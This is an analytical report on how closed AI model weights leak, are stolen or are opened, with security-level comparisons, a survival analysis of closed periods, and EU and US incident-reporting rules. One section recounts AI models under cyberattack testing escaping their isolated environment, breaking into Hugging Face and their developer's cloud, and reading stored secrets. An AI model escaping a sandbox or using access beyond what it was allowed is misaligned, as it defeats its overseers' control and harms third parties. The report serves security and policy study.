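A major reason these models have not leaked is probably that so few organisations hold the weights. OpenAI's models also run on Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic's on Amazon's and Google's. These partners earn money from the models and have large security teams. Ordinary customers receive only the models' outputs. Stability AI and Meta, by contrast, sent their weights to thousands of researchers, and Mistral gave a model to business customers whose staff it could not supervise.

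The theft from NovelAI's own repositories showed that weights can leak even when few people hold the files. The large developers also spend far more on security than a small subscription service can, though they rarely publish the amounts. After OpenAI's own models broke into some of its systems in July 2026, the company moved staff to security work and paused part of its training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

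Good security may help explain why these weights have not leaked, but the developers have also chosen not to publish them, and the obvious reason is money. If OpenAI published its best model, any hosting company could sell access to it without having paid for the training.

That reason is much weaker for old models. OpenAI stopped serving the original GPT-3 models in January 2024 and still has not published their weights, although people could already download better models for free by then. Users have also asked for the weights of GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user pleaded with Sam Altman to upload them to Hugging Face. Retiring a model does not by itself lead to an open release, and users are still waiting for Grok 3 as well.

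OpenAI may have decided, as xAI may have with Grok 3, that a release is not worth the work or would help competitors. Publishers could also use old weights as evidence about the training data in their copyright lawsuits. These reasons are guesses. xAI and NovelAI did publish old models, so a commercial developer can choose to do it.

It is hard to tell how much each of these factors matters, because the same few companies have all of them. A small developer with excellent security and no cloud partners, or a large developer that gave its best weights to hundreds of customers, would be a useful comparison, but the known cases include neither.

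Closed weights have not kept the models' abilities exclusive. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that can get most of what it wants this way has less reason to steal weights. But distillation requires using the developer's service, where the developer can detect it and close accounts.

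### How secure the weights are

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research institute RAND, lists 38 ways someone might attack a developer to get its weights. It also defines five security levels, each by the strongest kind of attacker it should probably stop. People now use this scale to compare developers' security.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical size of the operation |
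|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

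A $10 million operation would cost a state only a few per cent of the price of developing a leading model, so developers have to expect attacks at level 4, if not higher.

Developers have seldom said publicly which RAND security level they meet. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard called ASL-3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. The "3" comes from Anthropic's own scale, although the standard covers attackers similar to those at RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND levels as targets for models with various dangerous abilities, but these targets do not show which levels Google has met. In August 2026 OpenAI promised tighter control of access to its weights but did not give a level.

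The most recent assessment comes from security reviews that the *Financial Times* described on 4 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. A developer at that level can keep out criminal groups but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

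Anonymous sources are weak evidence for an exact level on RAND's scale, especially when the difference between "at" and "just below" a level could matter. But their accounts broadly agree with what Anthropic said about itself in 2025. Two and a half years after RAND published the scale, two of the leading developers apparently still could not be confident of preventing a determined state from stealing their weights.

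### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access so they could strengthen their defences first.

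Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had been using Mythos since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

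Anthropic failed to control who could use Mythos, but the model's weights seem to have stayed secure. Despite the headline, this was therefore not a leak in the sense used here. The group could send requests and read the answers, which was serious enough with a model that finds security flaws. There is no sign that anyone obtained the weight file. Neither Anthropic's statement nor Bloomberg's account, as Quiroz-Gutierrez relays it, mentions the weights, and no copy has appeared online.

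The difference matters because Anthropic could still close the route the group had used and check its records to see what the group had asked for. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable 5, in June over concerns that they could help hackers.

But monitoring helps only if someone notices a problem. The group used a restricted model from its first day without losing access, so Anthropic either had not recognised them as outsiders or had not yet acted. During that time, hosting the model protected its weights but did little to limit what the group could do with it.

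David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought such access was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies could probably use Mythos. By the same reasoning, sending the companies the weights would have been much worse. If 50 people at each company could copy the file, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it, as assumed for the earlier cases, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%.

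Lindner said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. It is plausible that China has used the model, since a state has more skill and time than a chat group. But access to the model is not evidence that China has the weights, which Anthropic protects separately from user accounts.

### The July 2026 breach at OpenAI and Hugging Face

Three months later, OpenAI's own models caused a more serious breach. The company was testing how good they were at cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got out of the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

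The models also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that by 19 July the models had administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and had read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials for other systems. This raises the question of whether any of those credentials gave access to model weights.

OpenAI does not report in its 37-page account of the incident that the models accessed any weights. It says they took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. It states that the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. But it does not explicitly say that investigators checked for access to weights and ruled it out, and a company that had done so would probably mention it.

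OpenAI had locked down the research model's weights by 23 July. It later moved them to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps are not evidence that the weights had left OpenAI, because they make equal sense whether the company was responding to a theft or just preventing anyone from running a model that had attacked another company.

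No independent party has published an answer. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its main findings. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research studied why the models behaved as they did. Greenblatt (2026) states in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the extent of the security compromise was outside their agreement with OpenAI. Almost all of their data came from 7 to 13 July, so it does not cover 19 July, when the models gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

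In a letter to Sam Altman on 2 September, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had still not explained what had happened to the credentials and data the models took. His questions did not mention weights specifically, but a full answer would have had to cover them.

Hugging Face raises a separate concern because other organisations store their models there, including private ones. An altered public model could harm many users, but The Record reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform. The danger for private models is copying, and OpenAI's list of what its models took does not include any private models.

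On the published evidence, the weights probably stayed where they were. The incident is still worrying for anyone who relies on weights staying closed. The models combined previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI considered safe enough to use, and about 1,200 copies of them shared what they had found. RAND defines its attackers by the number of people, time and money they need. If AI can do much of the attackers' work, a small criminal group may be able to mount an attack that took 100 professionals in 2024, and a developer with unchanged defences would be less secure against that group than before. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

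### Thefts that would stay secret

The theft of NovelAI's weights is known about largely because the files ended up online, and the LLaMA and miqu leaks became known because someone posted the files. A state that stole weights would have good reasons to keep them secret. Publishing them would give them to its rivals and prompt the developer to improve its security, perhaps closing the route the state hoped to use to steal the next model. A company that published stolen weights would also face lawsuits and could lose access to American suppliers.

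The absence of a leak is therefore good evidence against some kinds of theft and almost none against others. Let p be the chance that someone has stolen a model's weights, judged before considering whether they have appeared online, and let q be the chance that such a thief would have published them by now. Then:

chance of theft, given no public leak = p × (1 − q) ÷ (1 − p × q)

Suppose p, the initial estimate of the chance of theft, is 20%. If the likely thief is a hobbyist who would publish the weights nine times out of ten, the absence of a leak lowers that chance to about 2%. If the likely thief is a state that would publish them one time in 50, the chance is still just under 20%. The 20% is illustrative, but the contrast holds for any reasonable starting figure.

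Nobody has publicly leaked the weights of OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models, which fits reports that both companies are near RAND's security level 3. Their defences should stop most people who would post weights on 4chan. The attackers who could probably get past those defences are the least likely to tell anyone, so one would expect a long record without public leaks whether or not a state has copied the weights.

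A state that stole weights might sometimes publish them, for example to damage an American company's business by making its product free. But it could do similar damage by supporting open models from its own companies, without admitting to a theft.

The developer may not know about a theft either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not realise for about a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. A careful human thief would try much harder than these models did to avoid attention, and the victim might not announce the attack.

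A week is plenty of time to copy a model. A 100-megabit-per-second connection can carry about 7.5 TB in that time, enough for nine copies of an 816 GB file, the size of Muse Spark Open at 8 bits per weight. Developers can make copying harder by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights, which Anthropic said in 2025 it had begun to do. At one megabyte per second, one copy of that file would take more than nine days. The largest models benefit most from such a limit because they take longest to copy, but it only gives developers more time to notice the theft.

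After an intrusion, companies usually report what they did not find. In May 2026, attackers who had compromised a widely used software library reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took some credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised its intellectual property, according to NTD's *OpenAI Says No User Data Breached After Security Issue With Open-Source Library*. That finding is much more reassuring if OpenAI keeps complete records of who opens the weight files and a skilled intruder could not avoid or delete them, but outsiders cannot tell whether this is so.

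A theft might still come to light if a defector or an intelligence agency revealed it, or if a rival's model gave answers suspiciously close to the original's. But similar answers are now weak evidence of theft, because large-scale distillation also produces them. If one of the six companies accused in September had stolen Claude's weights and trained the model further, outsiders who noticed the resemblance would probably attribute it to distillation.

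## How long the closed periods lasted

Eight closed releases, from GPT-2 to Muse Spark 1.2, have been followed by a leak of the weights or an open release by the developer. The shortest closed period lasted three days and the longest just over a year.

| Model | First closed release | Weights public | Days | How it ended | What came out | Licence for the public | Standing on that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
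| NovelAI's image model | 3 Oct 2022 | 6 Oct 2022 | 3 | Theft | Apparently the served model, plus working files | None | No common test |
| Stable Diffusion | 10 Aug 2022 | 17 Aug 2022 | 7 | Leak from researchers | Research checkpoint | None for five days | No common test |
| LLaMA | 24 Feb 2023 | 3 Mar 2023 | 7 | Leak from researchers | The researchers' files | None | Ahead of GPT-3; GPT-4 came 11 days later |
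| miqu | 11 Dec 2023 | 28 Jan 2024 | 48 | Leak from a customer | Probably an early version, quantised | None | Behind GPT-4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 Aug 2026 | 15 Oct 2026 | 71 | Meta's release | Variant with extra safety training | Muse Model License | Behind Meta's own Muse Wonder |
| Grok-1 | 4 Nov 2023 | 17 Mar 2024 | 134 | xAI's release | Base model only | Apache 2.0 | About level with the open Mixtral |
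| GPT-2 | 14 Feb 2019 | 5 Nov 2019 | 264 | OpenAI's release | The full model | Modified MIT | Equal replica already public |
| Grok 2.5 | 13 Aug 2024 | 23 Aug 2025 | 375 | xAI's release | Tuned assistant | xAI's own | About 14 months behind |

Several of these figures are open to dispute. The figures for NovelAI and LLaMA could be off by a few days at most, while the figure for miqu could be as high as 123 days. The figure for GPT-2 is counted from the announcement, before any outsider had access.

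The length of Grok 2.5's closed period is the most uncertain. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, dates the launch of Grok 2 to 13 August 2024 and a later version, grok-2-1212, to 12 December. If xAI released the weights of the later version, as seems likely, they were closed for 254 days, not 375.

Epoch AI's data also give the best measure of how far behind a model was when it opened. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The December version of Grok 2 scores 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI launched 16 days before xAI published the weights, scores about 150. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 130 in June 2024, so Grok 2.5 was about 14 months behind the best closed models. It was also behind the best open models, since the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 140. The older models have no comparable scores, and the image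 models would need a different test.

### Leaks came first

Every leak came sooner after the model's deployment than any release by a developer. If the cause had no effect on how long the closed period lasted, the chance that the four shortest periods would all be leaks is one in 70. Eight cases are few, but there are good reasons to expect this pattern. Anyone who holds a file can copy it on the first day, and public interest is usually greatest around the launch. A developer normally wants to sell the model or study it before giving it away.

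In three of the four leaks, the developer had given the files to outsiders. OpenAI also shared GPT-2 with its partners, but this did not lead to a leak.

No leak in the table came after day 48. After that day, the models that developers later opened and six well-known models that are still closed spent a combined total of more than 20 years without a known leak. This record would not include a theft if the thief kept the weights secret. The models with many file holders or weak security dropped out early, and most of those left belong to companies that give the weights to very few people, so the record does not mean that a model becomes safe after seven weeks. If Google sent Gemini's weights to 4,000 researchers tomorrow, they could still leak even though the model has been closed for three years.

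The developers mostly opened models that had lost much of their commercial value. xAI had launched two newer generations of Grok before it published Grok 2.5. Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 and, as Kitson reports, the more advanced Muse Wonder before it opened Muse Spark 1.2. GPT-2 and Grok-1 had no successor on the market, but anyone could already download a model about as good as either.

This pattern fits companies' incentives. A company earns money from a closed model but misses out on improvements that outsiders would make. The income shrinks once customers can get something better or cheaper, so the case for opening the model gets stronger with time. Opening is still not inevitable, as OpenAI has not released GPT-3's weights.

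LLaMA and miqu leaked while they were still new and unusually good for downloadable models, so leaks can matter more than one would expect from how few there have been.

*How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an essay by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, argues that developers used to delay releasing weights mainly for safety reviews and now do so mainly for commercial reasons. The four developer releases broadly fit this account. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared misuse, while xAI and Meta were already selling their models or offering them in their own products. RedMonk also thinks the delays are getting longer, but these four cases do not support that, since the delays lasted 264, 134, 375 and 71 days, in order of opening.

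Open models usually trail closed ones by about four months, and three of the four developer releases took longer than that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its reports on the subject, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year. Grok 2.5, which needs eight data-centre GPUs, was released openly after 375 days. By then, an equally capable model that ran on one consumer card was probably available.

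Muse Spark 1.2, which stayed closed for 71 days, is the exception. That period was shorter than the usual gap, but this mattered little because Meta was not ahead of its rivals.

Whether weights are leaked or officially released also affects which version people get. A developer can choose which version to publish, as xAI did with Grok-1 and Meta did with Muse Spark Open, while a leaker passes on whatever files they have.

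### Counting the models that are still closed

The calculations below begin with seven of the eight cases, excluding Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had promised open weights from the start, so that model's closed period was mainly a short wait before a planned release. The other seven closed periods lasted 3, 7, 48, 71, 134, 264 and 375 days, with a median of 71 days.

The figure of 71 days understates how long closed periods typically last, because it covers only those that have ended. It leaves out GPT-3, which had been closed for 2,368 days by 5 December 2026. That is a minimum, because GPT-3 could stay closed for many more days.

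If a model's weights are still closed, only the minimum length of its closed period is known. Statisticians call this a censored observation and handle it with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial ends with some patients still alive. Muse Spark 1.2 was a censored observation on 3 September 2026, when RedMonk noted that Meta had promised to open Muse Spark but had not yet done so. By then, version 1.2 had been closed for 29 days. Meta published the weights six weeks later, so the closed period lasted 71 days.

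The usual way to include censored observations is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It estimates S(t), the share of models still closed t days after their first release:

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every ending up to day t

Days are counted from each model's launch. For each day on which at least one closed period ended, d is the number of models that opened or leaked at that age, and n is the number still closed and under observation just before. Each bracket is the share of those n models that stayed closed beyond that day. Multiplying the brackets gives the share that stayed closed beyond all of those days. A censored model counts towards n until observation of it ends, and never counts towards d.

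The calculation below adds six well-known models to the seven, for a total of 13. By 5 December 2026, Muse Spark 1.0 had been closed for 241 days, Grok 3 for 656, Gemini 1.0 for 1,095, GPT-4 and the first Claude for 1,362 each, and GPT-3 for 2,368.

| Day | Model | Still closed just before (n) | Ended (d) | 1 − d/n | Share still closed, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | NovelAI | 13 | 1 | 0.923 | 92% |
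| 7 | LLaMA | 12 | 1 | 0.917 | 85% |
| 48 | miqu | 11 | 1 | 0.909 | 77% |
| 71 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 10 | 1 | 0.900 | 69% |
| 134 | Grok-1 | 9 | 1 | 0.889 | 62% |
| 264 | GPT-2 | 7 | 1 | 0.857 | 53% |
| 375 | Grok 2.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.833 | 44% |

Eight models remained after Grok-1 opened, but n falls to seven by day 264 because Muse Spark 1.0 was only 241 days old. It is too early to know whether that model will remain closed for 264 days.

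The estimated median is the first day on which the share still closed is 50% or less. That is now day 375, more than five times the figure from the ended cases alone. After that, the estimated share still closed stays at 44%, because no model in the list opened at a greater age. This does not mean that 44% of models stay closed for good, since only a handful have been observed for more than two years and one release of GPT-3's weights would change the estimate.

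The same calculation can separate leaks from developer releases. For each closed period that ended, it divides the share still closed just before by n and adds the result to the total for leaks or for developer releases. After 375 days, an estimated 23% had leaked, 33% had been opened by the developer and 44% were still closed.

Even if these 13 models had been a random sample, the standard formula would give a margin of error of about 28 percentage points on the last figure, so the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 72%.

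The rate at which closed periods ended also fell after the first 50 days, from one ending for every 186 days that models spent closed to one for every 1,857. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a constant rate as a simple benchmark to model how long attackers and defenders need to get a substitute for a withheld model. Applied to closed periods, a constant rate would predict too few endings in the first weeks and too many in later years.

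### How much the result depends on the list

Seven of the 13 models are on the list because their closed periods ended in a way that attracted attention, and the other six because they are famous, so the list is not a random sample. The ratio of closed periods that have ended to those that have not therefore depends largely on who drew up the list, and small changes to the list have a large effect on that ratio.

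| Models counted | Median closed period | Still closed after 375 days |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ended cases only | 71 days | 0% |
| The same seven and six still closed | 375 days | 44% |
| The 13, with Grok 2.5 dated from December 2024 | 264 days | 44% |
| The 13, plus Stable Diffusion and Kimi K3 | 264 days | 38% |
| The 13, plus four more long-closed models | Not reached | 58% |
| The 13, counting only the version users were served | Not reached | 66% |

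Commey reports that Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service at launch and published the weights 11 days later. By a strict definition, this was a closed release. The median closed period of 375 days excludes Stable Diffusion, and adding that model alone lowers the median to 264 days.

The four extra models are Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which had been closed for 936 to 1,243 days. Adding all four, or any two of them, keeps the estimated share of models still closed above half, so the estimate has no median.

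In the last row, the closed period ends only when the public gets the version that users had been served. Under this stricter test, Grok-1's chatbot, the hosted Muse Spark 1.2 and Mistral Medium all count as still closed. This test suits auditors of a deployed model, but it is too strict for judging the risk of misuse.

A larger list would change the estimate even more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, 45 of them available only through an API. Grok 3 is presumably one of the 45. Adding the other 44 to the 13 models above would raise the estimated share still closed after 375 days from 44% to 88%, if all 44 were still closed at that age. Nobody seems to have checked all 44, but none of the eight endings in the first table involves a model first released in 2025.

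Adding Chinese models would instead lower the estimate. RedMonk reports that developers of Chinese open models typically release the weights 10 to 14 days after the announcement or hosted launch, while American developers have often taken 100 days or more, if they released the weights at all. It does not list the models behind these ranges. Kimi K3's 11 days fit the Chinese range, and three of the four developer releases in the table fit the American one. Adding ten Chinese releases with delays of 10 to 14 days to the original 13 would lower the median to two weeks or less.

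The average length of the closed period is of little use to a regulator because it combines companies with different policies, such as one that routinely publishes weights two weeks after launch and one that has never opened its main models. A regulator would find it more useful to know how many outsiders have the weights and whether the developer has announced a plan to publish them.

The models are also less independent than the calculation requires. OpenAI, Meta and xAI each account for three of the 13. If Musk kept his promise to open Grok 3, he might well open Grok 4 on the same day, and one decision would appear in the data as two endings. The list also mixes language models with an image generator, NovelAI, that is small enough to run on a gaming computer. Without NovelAI, the median stays at 375 days only if the six closed language models are still included, and there is no group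 of long-closed image models to compare NovelAI with.

### What the existing datasets record

A better estimate would need a list of models chosen when they launched, before anyone knew which would become open, and the date of every later change in access. No published dataset seems to have both.

Commey comes closest, with release dates for five models taken from their developers' own announcements. The models are GPT-2, Kimi K3, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. The last three had no public closed period because their weights came out on the day they were announced, so they add nothing to an estimate of how long such periods last. Commey chose the five to illustrate different kinds of release and states that they cannot show how common each kind is.

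RedMonk's figures are broader but harder to check. RedMonk tracks 96 models, 51% of them open in some form, and gives Llama 3.1 a delay of 96 days, where Commey has none. RedMonk probably counted from 18 April 2024, when Meta released the first Llama 3 models and said it was still training a larger one. Meta released that larger model 96 days later as part of Llama 3.1. Nobody outside Meta could use it in the meantime, so the delay followed an early announcement rather than a closed release.

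RedMonk also mentions a possible case not in the table. Alibaba first kept its Qwen 3.8-Max model closed, then released a 27-billion-parameter version under an open-source licence and the full 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a more restrictive one. RedMonk does not give the dates.

The largest collection is Epoch AI's database. Its documentation describes 3,731 models, with a single publication date for nearly all and a single accessibility label for 2,881. The database has no field for the date access changed. The publication date can be the date of the paper, the announcement or the release. When Epoch AI knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and when it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. These dates are accurate enough for studying trends over a decade, but a two-week error is longer than the whole closed period of LLaMA or NovelAI's model.

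A researcher could look for changed labels by comparing old and new copies of the database, such as the copy from 12 February 2026 that Stanford HAI used. This works only if someone updates the labels. Grok 2 still has the label "API access" in a table that Epoch AI published with its October 2025 comparison of open and closed models. The table includes a model from 15 October, so it was updated more than seven weeks after xAI published Grok 2's weights. A researcher relying on that label would have counted Grok 2 as still closed.

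*Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), a Stanford project that maps how AI models, datasets and applications depend on one another, has a similar limitation. Each entry has one creation date and one description of access, which for GPT-3 is "limited". Anyone can propose an edit through GitHub, so the edit history may preserve earlier descriptions, but the edits would date from when a volunteer noticed a change, possibly long after it happened. The project also picks models for their social importance, so it would probably miss a little-known closed model that opened quietly.

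*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that access to a model may change over time, but sorts models into open and closed to simplify its analysis. Solaiman, who classified systems by their original form of release, found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters had mostly been fairly open and that large companies tended to keep more powerful ones closed. Both approaches work for comparing the effects of open and closed models at one moment, but neither can measure how often models move between the groups.

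Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: when the developer announces it, when people can use a hosted version, when they can download the weights, and when particular groups can actually run it. The second and third dates would be enough to measure most closed periods. For a gated release, the record would also need the date the first outsider received the files. Mistral has never published that date for miqu. Leaks would also need their own entries, because a developer has little reason to update its release page when someone else publishes its model.

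## What current rules require when closed weights become public

A safety assessment of a closed model usually relies partly on protections that work only on the developer's servers, such as filters and the power to close accounts. That part of the assessment no longer holds once the weights are public. In the European Union, a developer probably has to redo the assessment before releasing the weights. California, New York and Illinois do not clearly require this, and a developer there must report a theft of weights only after it has led to death or injury.

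### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Article 55 places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

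The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into procedures and deadlines. Signing it is voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. CSET reports that regulators will assume a developer who follows the Code complies with the Act, though under the Code itself, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that has not signed must show compliance another way.

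A signatory must report the theft of a model's weights to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, within five days of becoming aware of it. A reasonable suspicion of theft is enough to require a report, even if no harm has followed. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

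The Code defines theft of weights, or "exfiltration", as access or transfer from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. This clearly covers an intrusion like the one at NovelAI. The miqu leak is a harder case, because the employee who posted the file apparently had permission to use it. But the employee had no permission to publish it, and the Code counts insiders and accidental leaks among the threats developers must guard against, so a cautious developer would report such a leak.

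The five-day deadline comes from the Code. The Act only requires reports "without undue delay", and its definition of a serious incident lists harms such as deaths and damage to property, not the loss of weights. A developer that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it need not report a theft that has caused no such harm. Latham & Watkins also say that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

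A signatory that plans to open a model's weights may have to update its Model Report, in which it justifies its view that the model's risks are acceptable. Signatories must update the report when they have grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds, for example because the model's "affordances" have changed or will change. An appendix lists release and distribution strategies under affordances and other sources of risk. If a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, the signatory must finish a full new risk assessment before the change reaches the market.

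The Code gives keeping the weights private at first as an example of a safety measure, and opening them removes that measure. A developer's objection that publishing an existing file does not change the model would therefore be weak. Still, the Code does not state outright that opening the weights requires a new assessment.

Even if it does, the AI Office may see the result too late, because the developer has five business days after confirming an update to share it and can publish the weights first. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

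The Code's minimum security standard also requires signatories to plan for insiders and for outside groups comparable to ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is close to level 3 on RAND's scale. This duty ends when the public can download the weights, and it does not apply to a model less capable than at least one open-weight model. Since open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, a developer may no longer have to secure a model's weights while it is still selling access to that model. Someone who obtained the weights could still use them to help attack the hosted version.

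### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no equivalent binding federal law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the federal regime for frontier models as voluntary. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the three laws have nearly identical definitions.

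All three cover "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring count a handful of models over the threshold so far but cite a projection of about 30 by 2027.

Most of the models in the earlier cases fall well below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That gives about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. A model with Muse Spark 1.2's 42 billion active parameters would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers usually report using. The laws also count later training, such as reinforcement learning, so Muse Spark 1.2 might still reach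 it, but this is far from certain.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". The definition includes unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the current text of the RAISE Act, has the same condition, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

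| Rules | Must harm come first? | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | No | Five days after becoming aware | AI Office |
| California | Yes, death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Yes, the same | 72 hours after reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Yes, the same | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

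All three states also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model that could help build a weapon leaked, the developer would still not have to report the theft until someone had been hurt.

Even then, the developer might never find out, because misuse of a leaked model is hard to trace. None of the four leaks described earlier led to a known death or injury, so none would have been reportable under this rule even if the models had been large enough.

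New York first adopted a broader definition of a reportable incident. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a version of the RAISE Act that covered the compromise or release of weights if there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* likewise lists unauthorised access to weights. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text adopted California's condition, which removed a rule under which a dangerous theft could have been reportable before it hurt anyone.

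California's reporting duty did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The exclusion in the law's text is narrower, covering models that deceive their developer during a test designed to provoke deception. The injury condition is clear, though, so if the models had also copied OpenAI's weights onto the internet, the provision on weights would not have applied until someone was hurt. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but did not consider the work finished.

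### When a planned opening requires disclosure

The state laws require a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. "Deploy" means making the model available for others to use, modify or copy, so an API launch counts. If the developer publishes the same weights ten weeks later, the model is neither new nor modified, and on the most natural reading the laws do not require a second report.

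If a developer gives a covered model extra safety training before releasing the weights, as happened with Muse Spark Open, it may have to produce a new report because the model has changed. No new report is required if the developer releases the weights exactly as they ran on its servers. Each large developer also defines "substantially modified" in its own safety framework, a public document that the laws require, so it has considerable control over whether it must produce a new report.

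The framework can create a duty indirectly, because large developers must follow their own frameworks. A developer that has promised to reassess a model before releasing its weights breaks the law if it does not. In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the Illinois bill sets the same limits. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the law. But none of the three states requires developers to promise a reassessment.

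The laws also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that kept citing its server-side monitoring after the weights were public might break this rule. It could avoid the problem by no longer mentioning the monitoring.

Gated releases may not require a transparency report. In California and New York, the definition of "deploy" excludes giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Illinois also excludes giving them a model mainly for research, so under that definition a developer could probably send weights to thousands of researchers, as Meta did with LLaMA, without first publishing a report.

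### A model opened on day 71

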